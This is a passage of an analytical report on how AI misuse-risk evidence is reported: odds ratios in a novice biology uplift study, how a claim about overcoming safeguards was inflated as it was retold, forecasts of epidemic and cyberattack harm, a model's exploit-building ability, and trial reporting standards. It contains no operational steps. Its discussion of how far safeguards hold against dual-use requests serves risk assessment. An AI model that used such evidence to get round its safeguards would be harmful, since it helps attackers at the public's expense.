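Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 people who were not biologists on eight sets of tasks. ("In silico" means on a computer, and "dual-use" knowledge can be used for both good and harm.) Ten people, mostly with backgrounds in the humanities and social sciences, answered six sets of short questions, such as why a virus experiment had failed. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and worked on longer programming and design tasks, with up to 13 hours allowed for the longest.

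Participants alternated between tasks where they could use only the internet and tasks where they could also use several mid-2025 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. This made it less likely that one condition had more capable people. But participants knew when they had a model, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their expectations may have affected the results.

### What an odds ratio of 4.16 means

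Zhang and colleagues report the 4.16 in their results section with a 95% "odds-ratio confidence interval" of 2.63 to 6.87, and say that accuracy rose from approximately 5% to over 17%. Their abstract repeats the ratio and the interval but omits the words "odds ratio" and both accuracy rates, so someone who reads only the abstract can't tell what kind of ratio it is.

The two rates give a risk ratio of 17 / 5 = 3.4 and a risk difference of 12 percentage points. Starting from the odds ratio gives nearly the same answer:

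1. Without a model, 5% accuracy means odds of 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.053.
2. Multiplying by the odds ratio gives 0.053 × 4.16 = 0.219.
3. Converting back to a rate gives 0.219 / (1 + 0.219) = 18%.

This is a risk ratio of 3.6. The gap between 3.4 and 3.6 comes from rounding, since a baseline of 4.8% would lead to 17.3%. If 4.16 were a risk ratio, accuracy would have reached 21%.

Converting the interval the same way, with the baseline fixed at 5%, gives an accuracy with models of about 12% to 27%, a risk ratio of 2.4 to 5.3, and a gain of 7 to 22 points. Even the low end is a large improvement. But "4.16× more accurate" does not show that, at the central estimate, people with models still got more than 80% of answers wrong.

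The error is fairly small here because the baseline is low. With a higher baseline, the same odds ratio would mislead readers much more:

| Accuracy without a model | Accuracy with models, for an odds ratio of 4.16 | Actual risk ratio | Accuracy a reader would expect from "4.16 times" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 4.0 | 4% |
| 5% | 18% | 3.6 | 21% |
| 20% | 51% | 2.5 | 83% |
| 50% | 81% | 1.6 | 208%, which is impossible |

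At a baseline of 50%, models would add 31 correct answers per 100, compared with 13 at a baseline of 5%, even though the risk ratio would be less than half as large. An official who saw only "4.16" in both cases would not know that they differed.

The rates of 5% and 17% are also not simple averages. Zhang and colleagues describe them as adjusted for variability, and people with models averaged between 25% and 78% on seven of the tests. The two rates are most likely a statistical model's estimates for a question of typical difficulty, which can be far below the average when some questions are very hard. For example, if people answer one question correctly 1% of the time and another 70% of the time, the average is about 36%, but averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting back to a percentage gives 13%. It would therefore probably be another misreading to say that novices with models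 got 17% of the questions right.

### Rankings that depend on the measure

An official may want to know where models help most, for example to decide which subjects need the strictest filters. The study's scores for individual tests don't give a single answer. The last three columns of this table are calculated from those scores.

| Test | Internet only | With models | Risk difference in points | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
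|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.6 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 30.9 | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| Programming task on DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% | 61.1 | 4.7 | 17.5 |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

By risk ratio, models helped most with virology. By risk difference, they helped most with DNA fragments, and more with human pathogens than with virology. By odds ratio, DNA fragments rank first and human pathogens third. Zhang and colleagues switch between measures. They write that the gap on the pathogen test was "even larger" than on the virology test, which is true of the risk difference, but they illustrate it with a ratio, saying that people with models scored nearly four times as high. That ratio was larger on the virology test, at more than five.

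The large ratios are unreliable because people without a model gave so few correct answers. The virology test had 60 questions, and even if two people answered each one using only the internet, a score of 5.1% is about six correct answers. Two more correct answers would have cut the ratio from 5.4 to about 4.1, but the difference in scores only from 23 percentage points to 21. The ratio for DNA fragments is even less reliable because only 15 people did that task. The scores are consistent with one success among six people without a model and seven among nine people with one. A second success without a model would have halved the ratio, from 4.7 to 2.3.

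The scoring also kept the baseline low. Questions on the virology and pathogen tests can have several correct options, and people got credit only for choosing exactly the right set, so missing one option scored the same as missing them all. Zhang and colleagues also counted how many changes each answer needed to become correct, and people with models did better on that measure too. So the scoring rule did not create the benefit, though it may have made the ratio larger.

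The overall figure of 4.16 does not show how results varied by task. On Long-Form Virology, a multi-step design task, the two conditions did not differ significantly. Zhang and colleagues think this is because they gave everyone the scientific paper describing the method, so people had to interpret it but not find it. If that is right, much of a model's value on such a task comes from finding the right source. On another programming task, everyone scored zero in both conditions, so the difference was zero and the ratio was undefined.

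### The finding about safeguards

The claim about the models' safeguards grew stronger as people repeated it. In the results section, Zhang and colleagues wrote that 89.6% of participants with models gave "no indication of difficulty overcoming safeguards". In the abstract, the same 89.6% "reported little difficulty" in getting dual-use information. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research division, then described these participants in its summary as "indicating no meaningful barriers".

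The first version describes something that participants did not write. After each task, they wrote at least a paragraph of notes. The suggested topics included times when a model had been unhelpful or frustrating, but none mentioned safeguards. An AI model then labelled the notes that described a struggle with safety filters. The 89.6% are the cases without this label. Some of those participants may have had no trouble, some may have had trouble and not mentioned it, and others may never have asked for anything a filter would block.

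The figure has two further problems. The percentages that Zhang and colleagues give for participants with models cannot all come from a group of 57 or fewer people. They all match counts out of 77, so 89.6% is probably 69 of 77, with some people counted more than once. The AI model that did the labelling also applied the label "LLM refusal" to 25% of the cases with models and 22% of the cases without, which involved no model that could refuse. Either the label covered more than refusals by models or the labelling was unreliable.

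*Novice Uplift?*, a newsletter post written with the help of chatbots, argues that the lack of complaints is unsurprising because most of the tasks were too harmless to trigger safeguards. There is some support for this, since two of the four models that Zhang and colleagues ran on Long-Form Virology without any people refused most or all of the requests. But models also refused some requests on other tests, so the remaining tasks were not all harmless.

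The study shows that safeguards did not stop novices from benefiting on most of these tasks. It can't support the stronger conclusion that Zhang and colleagues draw, that safeguards "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use in realistic situations. Supporting that conclusion would require tasks that safeguards are meant to block and a comparison of the same models with and without safeguards.

### How other writers repeated the results

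In their abstract for ICLR, a major machine learning conference, Zhang and colleagues used the same wording for both findings and again did not call 4.16 an odds ratio. Other writers were unlikely to notice the problem unless they read the full paper closely.

In *Import AI 447*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, Clark quoted the 4.16 figure but also reported that accuracy had risen from about 5% to over 17%. He added that results varied between tests and might not replicate because so few people took part. This was the most informative of the retellings, and a reader could have divided 17 by 5 and seen that the result, 3.4, did not match 4.16. But he made the study sound even smaller than it was by writing that most tests had only one or two participants. Ten people worked through those tests, with one or two answering each question.

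*Novice Uplift?* used the same two rates to argue that the multiplier sounded more impressive than it was, because competence remained low even with models. This is fair, but the post also treated 4.16 as a ratio of accuracy.

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post, rounded the figure to "roughly 4x more accurate" and gave no rates. The 4.16 is an odds ratio, and the risk ratio is closer to 3.5, so 4 is still too high even though rounding down makes it look cautious. The post also changed the safeguards finding again, saying that nearly 90% of participants "reported no difficulty".

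Percentages can mislead as much as a ratio if a report omits the right comparison. The magazine article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026) used no ratios. It reported that novices with models scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 22% for leading experts. These figures are accurate, but they don't show uplift because the article left out the 5% that novices scored with only the internet. A reader could conclude that models add six percentage points, when they added about 23.

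This sentence would have prevented most of these problems: "On a typical question, about 17 in 100 answers were correct with models and 5 in 100 with only the internet, and results varied widely between tests."

### What the study establishes

The main result holds whichever measure is used. Novices with mid-2025 models did much better than novices with only the internet on seven of the eight sets of tasks, and the overall effect is too large to be due to chance. Novices with models also outscored experts with only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison. Two of those leads were modest, at 27.7% to 22.2% in virology and 41.3% to 31.0% on human pathogens. On the fourth test, in molecular biology, the experts led 32.5% to 25.3%.

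The novices' own contribution is less clear. On most tests with available figures, the best model alone scored higher than people using models. In molecular biology, for example, the models alone scored 49.2%, almost twice as much as the novices who could consult them. So people either asked poor questions or rejected good answers. They were also overconfident. When people with models said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for people without them. Anyone acting on such answers in a laboratory would often make mistakes they didn't expect.

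Zhang and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they suggest that models may be lowering the barrier of "tacit technical knowledge". Nobody in their study handled a sample, and Hong and colleagues found no significant difference when novices had to do the work in a real laboratory. *From Protocol to Pipette* concludes that the two studies measure different barriers, and that the intellectual ones are falling faster than the physical ones. It also describes how a novice could design an experiment with a model's help and then pay a company with trained staff or robots to carry it out, in which case success on a computer would matter directly. Neither study tested this, so the weak laboratory result is no reason to dismiss the computer-based one.

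The results also describe models that are well over a year old. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that by May 2026 the latest models alone scored between 55% and 61% on the virology test, about twice the score of the novices in the study. A novice who copied a newer model's answers could therefore do much better than those novices did, if the model agreed to answer. Safeguards have changed too. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), every version of that OpenAI model with its full safeguards refused requests for help evading the screening of DNA orders. That was one narrow test, but it is more relevant to a decision about current models than the 89.6% from 2025.

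## Forecasts that turn test results into probabilities of harm

Uplift studies don't measure how many people will attempt an attack or how much damage a successful one would do, but an official deciding how much to spend on prevention needs to know both. Since 2025, several groups of researchers have made forecasts to supply these estimates. The forecasts give absolute figures, such as the yearly chance of an epidemic, but much of their input is expert guesswork.

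### From uplift to risk

*Expected harm* is the average harm per year over a very long period:

expected yearly harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

An AI model can change the number of attempts, the chance that each attempt succeeds and the harm done by each success. If it multiplies these by a, b and c respectively, it multiplies the expected harm by a × b × c. An uplift study estimates only b, and only for its own participants and task.

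In the invented study, success rose from 4% to 8%, so b is 2. The same uplift result can lead to different forecasts of harm. Suppose someone attempts an attack once every ten years and a success kills 10,000 people. Expected deaths are 0.1 × 0.04 × 10,000 = 40 a year without the model and 80 with it. If the model also doubles the number of attempts, because people now think they have a chance, the figure is 160. If safeguards instead keep the model from three-quarters of attackers, the average chance of success is 5% and the figure is 50.

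In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) worked out a chain like this for the risk that a group of at most five people makes a virus and starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. He supposed that a trial had found a large uplift, with AI raising the share of science and engineering graduates who can make an influenza virus in a laboratory from 1% to 11%. He also supposed that AI could help them write a satisfactory attack plan.

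| Righetti's estimates, without AI → with AI | Biologists with laboratory PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would avoid being caught or stopped | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million able to | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
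| Resulting attacks per 1,000 years | 6.0 → 12.1 | 1.6 → 34.3 | 0.5 → 10.4 |

(The last row is calculated from the others. Righetti's own table labels the third row as the share who would be caught, but his results come out right only if it is the share who would not be.)

The last row adds up to about 8 attacks per 1,000 years without AI and 57 with it. Righetti gives each attack a 20% chance of starting an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from about 0.16% to 1.1%. His simulations produce nearly the same figures, 0.15% and 1.05%, a sevenfold increase.

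The trial he imagined would measure only the change from 1% to 11% among graduates. If nothing else in the table changed, the yearly risk would reach about 0.5%, roughly three times the baseline. The remaining two-thirds of the increase comes from his assumptions that AI would also help biologists and people without degrees, and that more people would try once they expected to succeed. These assumptions are plausible, but a trial with graduates could not test them.

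Six subject experts and five superforecasters then entered their own numbers. Their median estimates of the yearly risk were 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it, close to Righetti's. They had read a draft of his reasoning first, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently. They were very unsure, and more so with each step of the chain. Their typical ranges spanned a factor of about 10 for the number of capable people, 100 for the chance of an epidemic and 1,000 for expected deaths.

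### The epidemic forecast

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters to estimate the probability of harm directly for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, whether through an attack or a laboratory accident. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

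The same forecast can be stated in at least five ways:

| | Baseline | With the AI capability | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance in one year | 0.3% | 1.5% | 5 times, or 1.2 points more |
| Chance in ten years | 3% | 14% | 4.7 times, or 11 points more |
| Chance of a year without such an epidemic | 99.7% | 98.5% | 1.2 points less |
| Average time between epidemics | 333 years | 67 years | 267 years less |
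| Expected deaths per year, at least | 300 | 1,500 | 1,200 more |

The ten-year figures come from 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, where p is the yearly chance. They assume the risk stays the same for a decade, although the forecasters were asked only about 2028. The figures for expected deaths assume every epidemic kills exactly 100,000 people, the minimum for an epidemic to count.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* estimates the effect of safeguards in a scenario where AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. The median expert thought this would raise the risk to 1.25%. Protections against misuse of the models, together with compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, would then lower it to 0.4%. On these figures, the measures remove about 90% of the added risk and leave the total risk a third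 higher than the baseline. The abstract is easy to misread because it gives the 0.4% after a rise to 1.5%, which comes from a different scenario.

By April 2025, soon after the survey, OpenAI's o3 had matched the virologists, which the median respondent had not expected until after 2030. This doesn't necessarily mean that the yearly risk had already risen to 1.5%. Forecasters who expected the result in the 2030s may have pictured a model that was also far better at everything else, so its early arrival could mean that the test is a weaker sign of real danger than they had assumed.

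A later survey fits that explanation. After o3 had passed the test, Parry and colleagues asked 77 forecasters about 2028, and the median forecast was again 0.3%. The comparison is rough because the panel was different and the question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage.

The forecasts behind the median also varied widely. A quarter of these 77 forecasters put the risk at 0.005% (1 in 20,000) a year or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more. Those two values differ by a factor of 200, far more than the fivefold effect of the AI capability in the earlier survey. After learning the Active Site result, the 65 who answered again lowered their median from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their forecasts also moved closer together, but they had seen one another's answers, which can produce agreement without improving accuracy.

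Parry and colleagues also asked how the results of a future trial would change the forecast. If 25% of novices with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of those without, the median forecast rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory therefore slightly more than doubled the forecast risk. If half of the participants succeeded, the forecast was 1.3%.

This makes sense if novices are only one source of risk. Suppose they account for a share s of the baseline risk and AI multiplies their success by five. The total risk is then multiplied by 1 + 4s, which is 2.3 when s is one-third. With the same share, a tenfold uplift would multiply the total risk by 1 + 9s, or 4, which is close to the forecasters' 4.3. A reader who sees "five times" in a trial report and assumes that an outbreak has become five times as likely would be ignoring the risk from accidents, experts and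 governments.

### The cybercrime model

Cybercrime should be easier to forecast than bioterrorism, because attacks are common and there are records of them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents models of nine kinds of attack, from simple phishing to espionage by states. Each model has four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attacks each makes per year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage per success. The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step.

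The researchers first estimated annual losses in a world without useful AI. They then used two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, each with 40 hacking tasks, to ask how every factor would change if an AI could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. This takes a lot of work. For ransomware attacks on small businesses, each expert had to provide 50 estimates, join a discussion and then revise them. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part.

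The nine human experts worked only on the ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used five simulated experts, invented characters played by the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers also ran the simulated panel on the ransomware scenario to compare it with the humans.

The two panels' estimates of the chance of completing each step were on average within 6% of each other. The simulated experts often gave lower estimates, by up to 70%, for quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack. Because the factors are multiplied together, these gaps compound. If two estimates are each 70% lower, the total is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of what it would have been, an elevenfold difference. The human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated panel's.

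Nobody knows which panel was closer to the truth. Murray and colleagues think the simulated experts' estimates may have been systematically too low, but the humans also made mistakes. One apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure three times lower than it, and another gave the same answer however difficult the task was.

The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, but this may only be because one model played all five. Even different models tend to agree more than people do. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), the middle 90% of estimates ranged from 3.5% to 15.8% among models and from 0% to 70% among 1,321 AI researchers. A narrow range from a simulated panel is therefore poor evidence that a risk is well understood.

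With the best AI systems of late 2025, the estimated losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios. They fell for espionage by states and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts explained these decreases by saying that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But the decreases also came partly from how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. The baseline estimates often had a long tail of high values that pulled up the average. The simulated experts tended to give narrower, more symmetrical ranges, which lowered the average even where they expected little change. An official told that AI reduces the risk of espionage would therefore be relying on a result that is partly an artifact of the method.

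Murray and colleagues recommend against using their exact numbers for decisions, but they consider the results useful for comparing risks and seeing whether each is rising or falling. Their model assumes that attackers have full access to an AI's abilities, with no safeguards, and that defenders don't respond.

Commenters on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, an online post about this approach, questioned whether the chain is worth building. One guessed that asking experts directly about the outcome would work better, especially when they know more about a model than its test scores. Someone replying for the project conceded that relying on two benchmarks was probably its main limitation, and that some experts had found a task irrelevant to the step they were estimating. Direct questions take less work, but a single probability doesn't show why two experts disagree. Estimating each factor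 separately lets them see whether they disagree about the number of criminals or about what AI can do for those criminals.

### Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described a leap in hacking skill. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Sceptics thought the company was exaggerating, and some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar scores and had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviews the public evidence on two skills that people in the debate had often conflated: finding flaws in software and building *exploits*, which are methods of using a known flaw to make a program do something it should not.

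The gain in building exploits was clear. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into an index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The two models had looked equal partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview and both models scored near the maximum on several older tests.

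"Seven months ahead" means that the model reached its score about seven months earlier than expected from the trend. It isn't a ratio or a difference in success rates, so readers can't tell from it how many more attacks would succeed. The number is also only as meaningful as the trend.

No suitable benchmark for finding flaws left room for improvement, so Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 organisations had reported. The total was about 2.4 times its 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. The increase may not be due to the model's ability alone, because the number of flaws found also depends on how hard people look, and Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if companies had spent as much on running them.

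Other evidence was mixed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers. The model found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Curl is heavily checked software that people had already scanned with other AI tools. Its lead maintainer saw no sign that Mythos Preview was better than those tools, although there may have been little left to find. Epoch AI concluded that the practical gain in finding flaws was uncertain and probably consisted of fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws mattered. Comparing the old and new models on the same code with the same budget would help settle the question.

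Even a reliable figure for flaws found would not measure harm, because defenders also use AI to find flaws. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, by a co-author of the Epoch AI review, argues that AI's ability to find flaws will eventually favour defence, after a difficult period in 2026 and 2027 while organisations are slow to install fixes. Building exploits mostly favours attackers. Epoch AI expected that if these abilities became widely available, organisations would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks.

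Turning that warning into a probability requires another forecast. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) surveyed a small group of cybersecurity experts and forecasters about data-destroying worms, which are malicious programs that spread by themselves. When respondents assumed that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to build elite exploits, their median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. An index that puts a model seven months ahead of trend does not show whether AI has enabled that many attackers to build such exploits.

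### The dispute over absolute figures for rare catastrophes

Murray and colleagues argue that test results are only a substitute for harm, which is what matters. On the strictest version of this view, absolute figures are the only honest basis for a decision. Righetti's central estimates imply 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, which he values at about $100 billion. An official can compare that with the cost of safeguards and with other threats to public health. A ratio alone could not support Righetti's conclusion that the risk called for targeted safeguards and "not overreaction".

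But "an extra 1.2 percentage points" can make a possible catastrophe look negligible. The usual remedy is to multiply the probability by the harm. In the epidemic forecast, 1.2 percentage points times 100,000 deaths is 1,200 expected deaths a year. If the epidemic were as deadly as COVID-19, which Righetti says killed about 20 million people, the same increase would be 240,000 expected deaths a year.

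Expected harm therefore depends heavily on the worst cases, which are the hardest to estimate. Righetti gave his reviewers the example of an epidemic with a 50% chance of killing 10,000 people, a 40% chance of killing 100,000 and a 10% chance of killing 10 million. The average is 5,000 + 40,000 + 1,000,000, or about 1.05 million deaths, and 96% of it comes from the least likely outcome. His text gives 1.4 million, apparently an arithmetic error. In his review of historical epidemics, most estimates of the average death toll were between 1 million and 4.5 million, but fell to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million when he left out events that killed more than 100 million.

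The word "expected" can mislead. Righetti reports about 2,000 expected deaths a year without AI and 14,000 with it, but multiplying his yearly probabilities by his average of 2.5 million deaths gives about 3,750 and 26,000. His reported figures seem to be the medians of his simulations. When a few outcomes are enormous, the median is well below the average, so a report that gives medians as expected harm understates the harm implied by its own assumptions.

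An average also doesn't show whether deaths occur steadily or in rare disasters. The epidemic would kill nobody in almost every year and at least 100,000 people in a rare year. A government might reasonably prepare differently for this than for road accidents with the same average toll. Murray and colleagues suggest that decision makers may prefer the probability that harm exceeds a stated amount. Policymakers also may not respond in proportion to bigger numbers. In Toma and Bell's experiment, American federal officials valued an impact ten times as large only about twice as highly.

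More fundamentally, the absolute figures rest on guesswork. Biological terrorism killed nine people between 1970 and 2019, according to research that Righetti cites, so history offers little evidence about attacks that could kill 100,000. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review by researchers from universities and AI companies, judged the existing studies immature and often speculative. Later trials have improved the evidence on what novices can do with a model, but not on how many people would attempt an attack.

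The choice of baseline can greatly affect a decision, even if everyone accepts that AI multiplies the risk by five. A forecaster with a baseline of 0.005% a year would expect AI to add 0.02 percentage points, or 20 deaths a year if each epidemic kills 100,000 people. One with a baseline of 1% would expect it to add 4 points, or 4,000 deaths a year. These baselines mark the ends of the middle half of Parry and colleagues' panel, so a quarter of the forecasters were at or below the lower one and a quarter were at or above the higher one. Experience won't soon show which baseline is right. The probability of ten years without such an epidemic would be 97% if the yearly risk were 0.3% and 86% if it were 1.5%, so a decade without one would be only weak evidence against the higher figure.

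Defenders of absolute figures can answer that readers will guess the baseline if a report leaves it out. In experiments, patients and members of the public who heard only a ratio supplied their own baseline. An official who pays for safeguards after reading "five times" has also assumed something about how often attacks occur, but nobody can check that assumption because it isn't written down. Murray and colleagues similarly argue that publishing uncertain numbers lets experts see exactly where they disagree. This is a good argument for publishing the whole range, but it doesn't justify giving a minister "0.3%" as if someone had measured it.

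The remaining objection to reporting a risk difference, that it hides the ratio researchers measured, applies to trials but not to the epidemic survey. In a trial, reporting "1.2 points" would obscure the measured ratio by combining it with an assumed baseline. The survey's fivefold increase came from dividing one median forecast by another, so it is as much a matter of judgement as the 0.3%.

Ratios may still be easier to agree on than baselines. Righetti estimated a sevenfold increase, his reviewers as a whole estimated sixfold, and the subject experts estimated threefold, while their typical ranges for the baseline ran from 0.01% to 1%. But in the cybercrime model, the human and simulated experts disagreed more than tenfold about the increase. Where the ratio is more reliable than the baseline, giving officials the ratio and a range of baselines lets them redo the calculation when new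 intelligence about attackers arrives, which they can't do with "1.2 points" alone.

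## Reporting standards and a one-page brief for a decision maker

The main reporting standard for medical trials requires both a ratio and a difference. Standards for AI evaluations are newer and cover details that don't apply to medicine, such as a model's version and safeguards, but they give little guidance on how to state a result to an official. A one-page brief can draw on both kinds of standard.

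### What medicine requires

CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) is a checklist for published reports of randomized trials. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) presents the current version, which has 30 items and replaces the one from 2010. Under item 26, a report should give the result in each group and the size of the effect with its uncertainty. For yes-or-no outcomes, it should give the effect in both absolute and relative terms.

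*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* illustrates the rule with a trial on premature babies. Of 1,344 babies who received a treatment early, 31.9% had died or still needed oxygen by their due date, compared with 38.2% of 1,346 babies whose doctors waited and treated selectively. The risk ratio was 0.84 (0.75 to 0.93) and the risk difference was −6.3 percentage points (−9.9 to −2.7).

*Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, an extension of the CONSORT 2010 statement, gives reasons to report both ratios and absolute differences. Ratios carry over better to groups with a different baseline risk, but on their own they can exaggerate effects on rare outcomes.

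Most medical trials break the rule of reporting both a relative and an absolute measure. *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* cites reviews in which only 8% to 20% of trials gave both, and the absolute measure was missing more often. *Estimating relative risks and risk differences in randomised controlled trials* (Thompson, Watson and colleagues, 2025) covers 308 trials from four leading journals, all of which gave at least one of the two. Of these, 137 gave a risk ratio and 244 gave a risk difference, so only 73 (24%) gave both. The study excluded another 191 reports that gave neither, and including them would lower the share to about 15%.

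The rule may be stricter than necessary. *Current practice in analysing and reporting binary outcome data*, which found 8% compliance, argues that the rate in each group plus either measure can convey the full result. That is right for the estimates, since anyone can subtract or divide two rates, but less convincing for the intervals, which few officials could calculate themselves.

Journals can send back an incomplete report. In a review of 16,604 trials cited by Hopewell and colleagues, journals that endorsed CONSORT had more complete reporting on 25 of 27 checklist items, although this doesn't prove that endorsement was the cause. AI developers publish their own system cards, so no editor can require them to add a missing baseline.

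### Summary-of-findings tables

GRADE is a system for rating medical evidence, and its summary-of-findings tables are the closest thing medicine has to a standard brief. Each row covers one outcome and gives the risk with and without treatment out of the same number of people, the ratio of the two risks, the number of participants, and a rating of certainty from "high" to "very low". Evidence from randomized trials starts at "high", and reviewers lower the rating for problems such as wide confidence intervals or participants who differ from the people the decision is about.

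The invented trial, in which 4 of 100 people succeeded without the model and 8 of 100 with it, might look like this:

| Outcome | Without the model | With the model | Risk ratio | Participants | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completes the task | 40 per 1,000 | 80 per 1,000 (25 to 257) | 2.0 (0.6 to 6.4) | 200 | Very low |

The range of 25 to 257 comes from the usual method, which multiplies the baseline by each end of the ratio's interval. As with the Active Site trial, this method ignores the uncertainty in the baseline, so it overstates the largest plausible gain, giving almost 22 extra successes per 100 people instead of 11. In medicine, records of thousands of patients may make the baseline nearly certain, but here it is estimated from four successes. A brief on a single uplift trial should therefore give the interval calculated directly for the difference.

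An official might also misread a certainty rating of "very low" as meaning very low risk, when it means that the true effect could be very different from the estimate.

### STREAM

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes 28 criteria for reporting how AI models perform on chemical and biological benchmarks. It draws on consultations with 23 experts from government, universities, campaign groups and AI companies. Most of the criteria cover how a test was run, such as how many questions it had, who graded the answers and which safeguards were active.

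The criteria on interpretation are the most useful for a decision maker. A report should state what the developer concluded, what evidence would have changed that conclusion, and whether anyone registered this in advance. It should also predict how the model's performance may change over the next few months, state how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, and describe any serious disagreement.

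In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied the criteria to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Eight of the 23 criteria were fully met by at least one report, another eight were only ever partly met, and seven were not met by any report. No report gave an example question or stated what results would have led to a different conclusion. On each report's best-documented test, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, the Opus 4 report 11 of 23 and the Gemini report 5 of 19.

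All three graders had helped write the standard, though they sent their judgments to the companies for comment. The reports also came out before the standard existed, and practice may have improved since. But in July 2026, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still found that leading developers' safety frameworks sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds and truly independent audits.

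Small omissions in a report can hide a large change in a model's ability. The o3 report gave a score of 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, the same as for the older o1, which suggests no progress. But OpenAI had used an easier version of the test, with a single correct answer per question. When SecureBio, which created the test, ran the version it recommends, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

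STREAM is a standard for expert reviewers. It covers benchmarks rather than trials with people, though an appendix on uplift studies recommends describing the participants, their training in using AI, the safeguards and the size of effect the trial could detect. The appendix doesn't specify whether to give rates, ratios or both. One of the standard's example answers sets a danger threshold of a "novice uplift effect of at least 30 percentage points" without giving a baseline. The appendix refers researchers to CONSORT, which does include a rule on rates and ratios.

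### The guidelines for randomized trials

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (May 2026) comes closer to what a brief needs. Its 33 guidelines recommend following CONSORT, stating effects in their original units with an interval, and giving policymakers plain-language summaries and GRADE-style tables.

The guidelines include a template for stating a claim. For the invented trial, it would read roughly: "Among science students asked to produce a harmless virus, access to the model caused an estimated change of 4 successes per 100 people (−3 to 11), compared with internet access alone, over eight weeks; applying this to other people or tasks requires additional evidence." This is far better than "the model doubles success", but it leaves out the baseline, and "caused" is too strong for an effect that could be zero.

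The guidelines recommend a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05 for new claims about AI's effects, to avoid false alarms in a young field. With this stricter threshold, tests for dangerous capabilities will miss more real effects. If a model raised the success rate from 4% to 8%, a trial with 100 people per group would have about a one in five chance of a significant result at 0.05, and about one in twenty at 0.005. For a 90% chance, it would need about 740 people per group at 0.05 and 1,170 at 0.005.

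The guidelines partly avoid this problem by advising researchers to describe evidence as "suggestive", "strong" or "very strong" rather than as significant or not significant. None of those labels suits the invented trial, which is weak evidence both for an effect and against one. The guidelines also acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

### Results with and without safeguards

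A success rate has a different meaning depending on whether the model could refuse to help. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that officials need both results. A test without safeguards estimates what someone could do after stealing the model or getting round its filters. A test with safeguards estimates what an ordinary user could do. They distinguish four cases:

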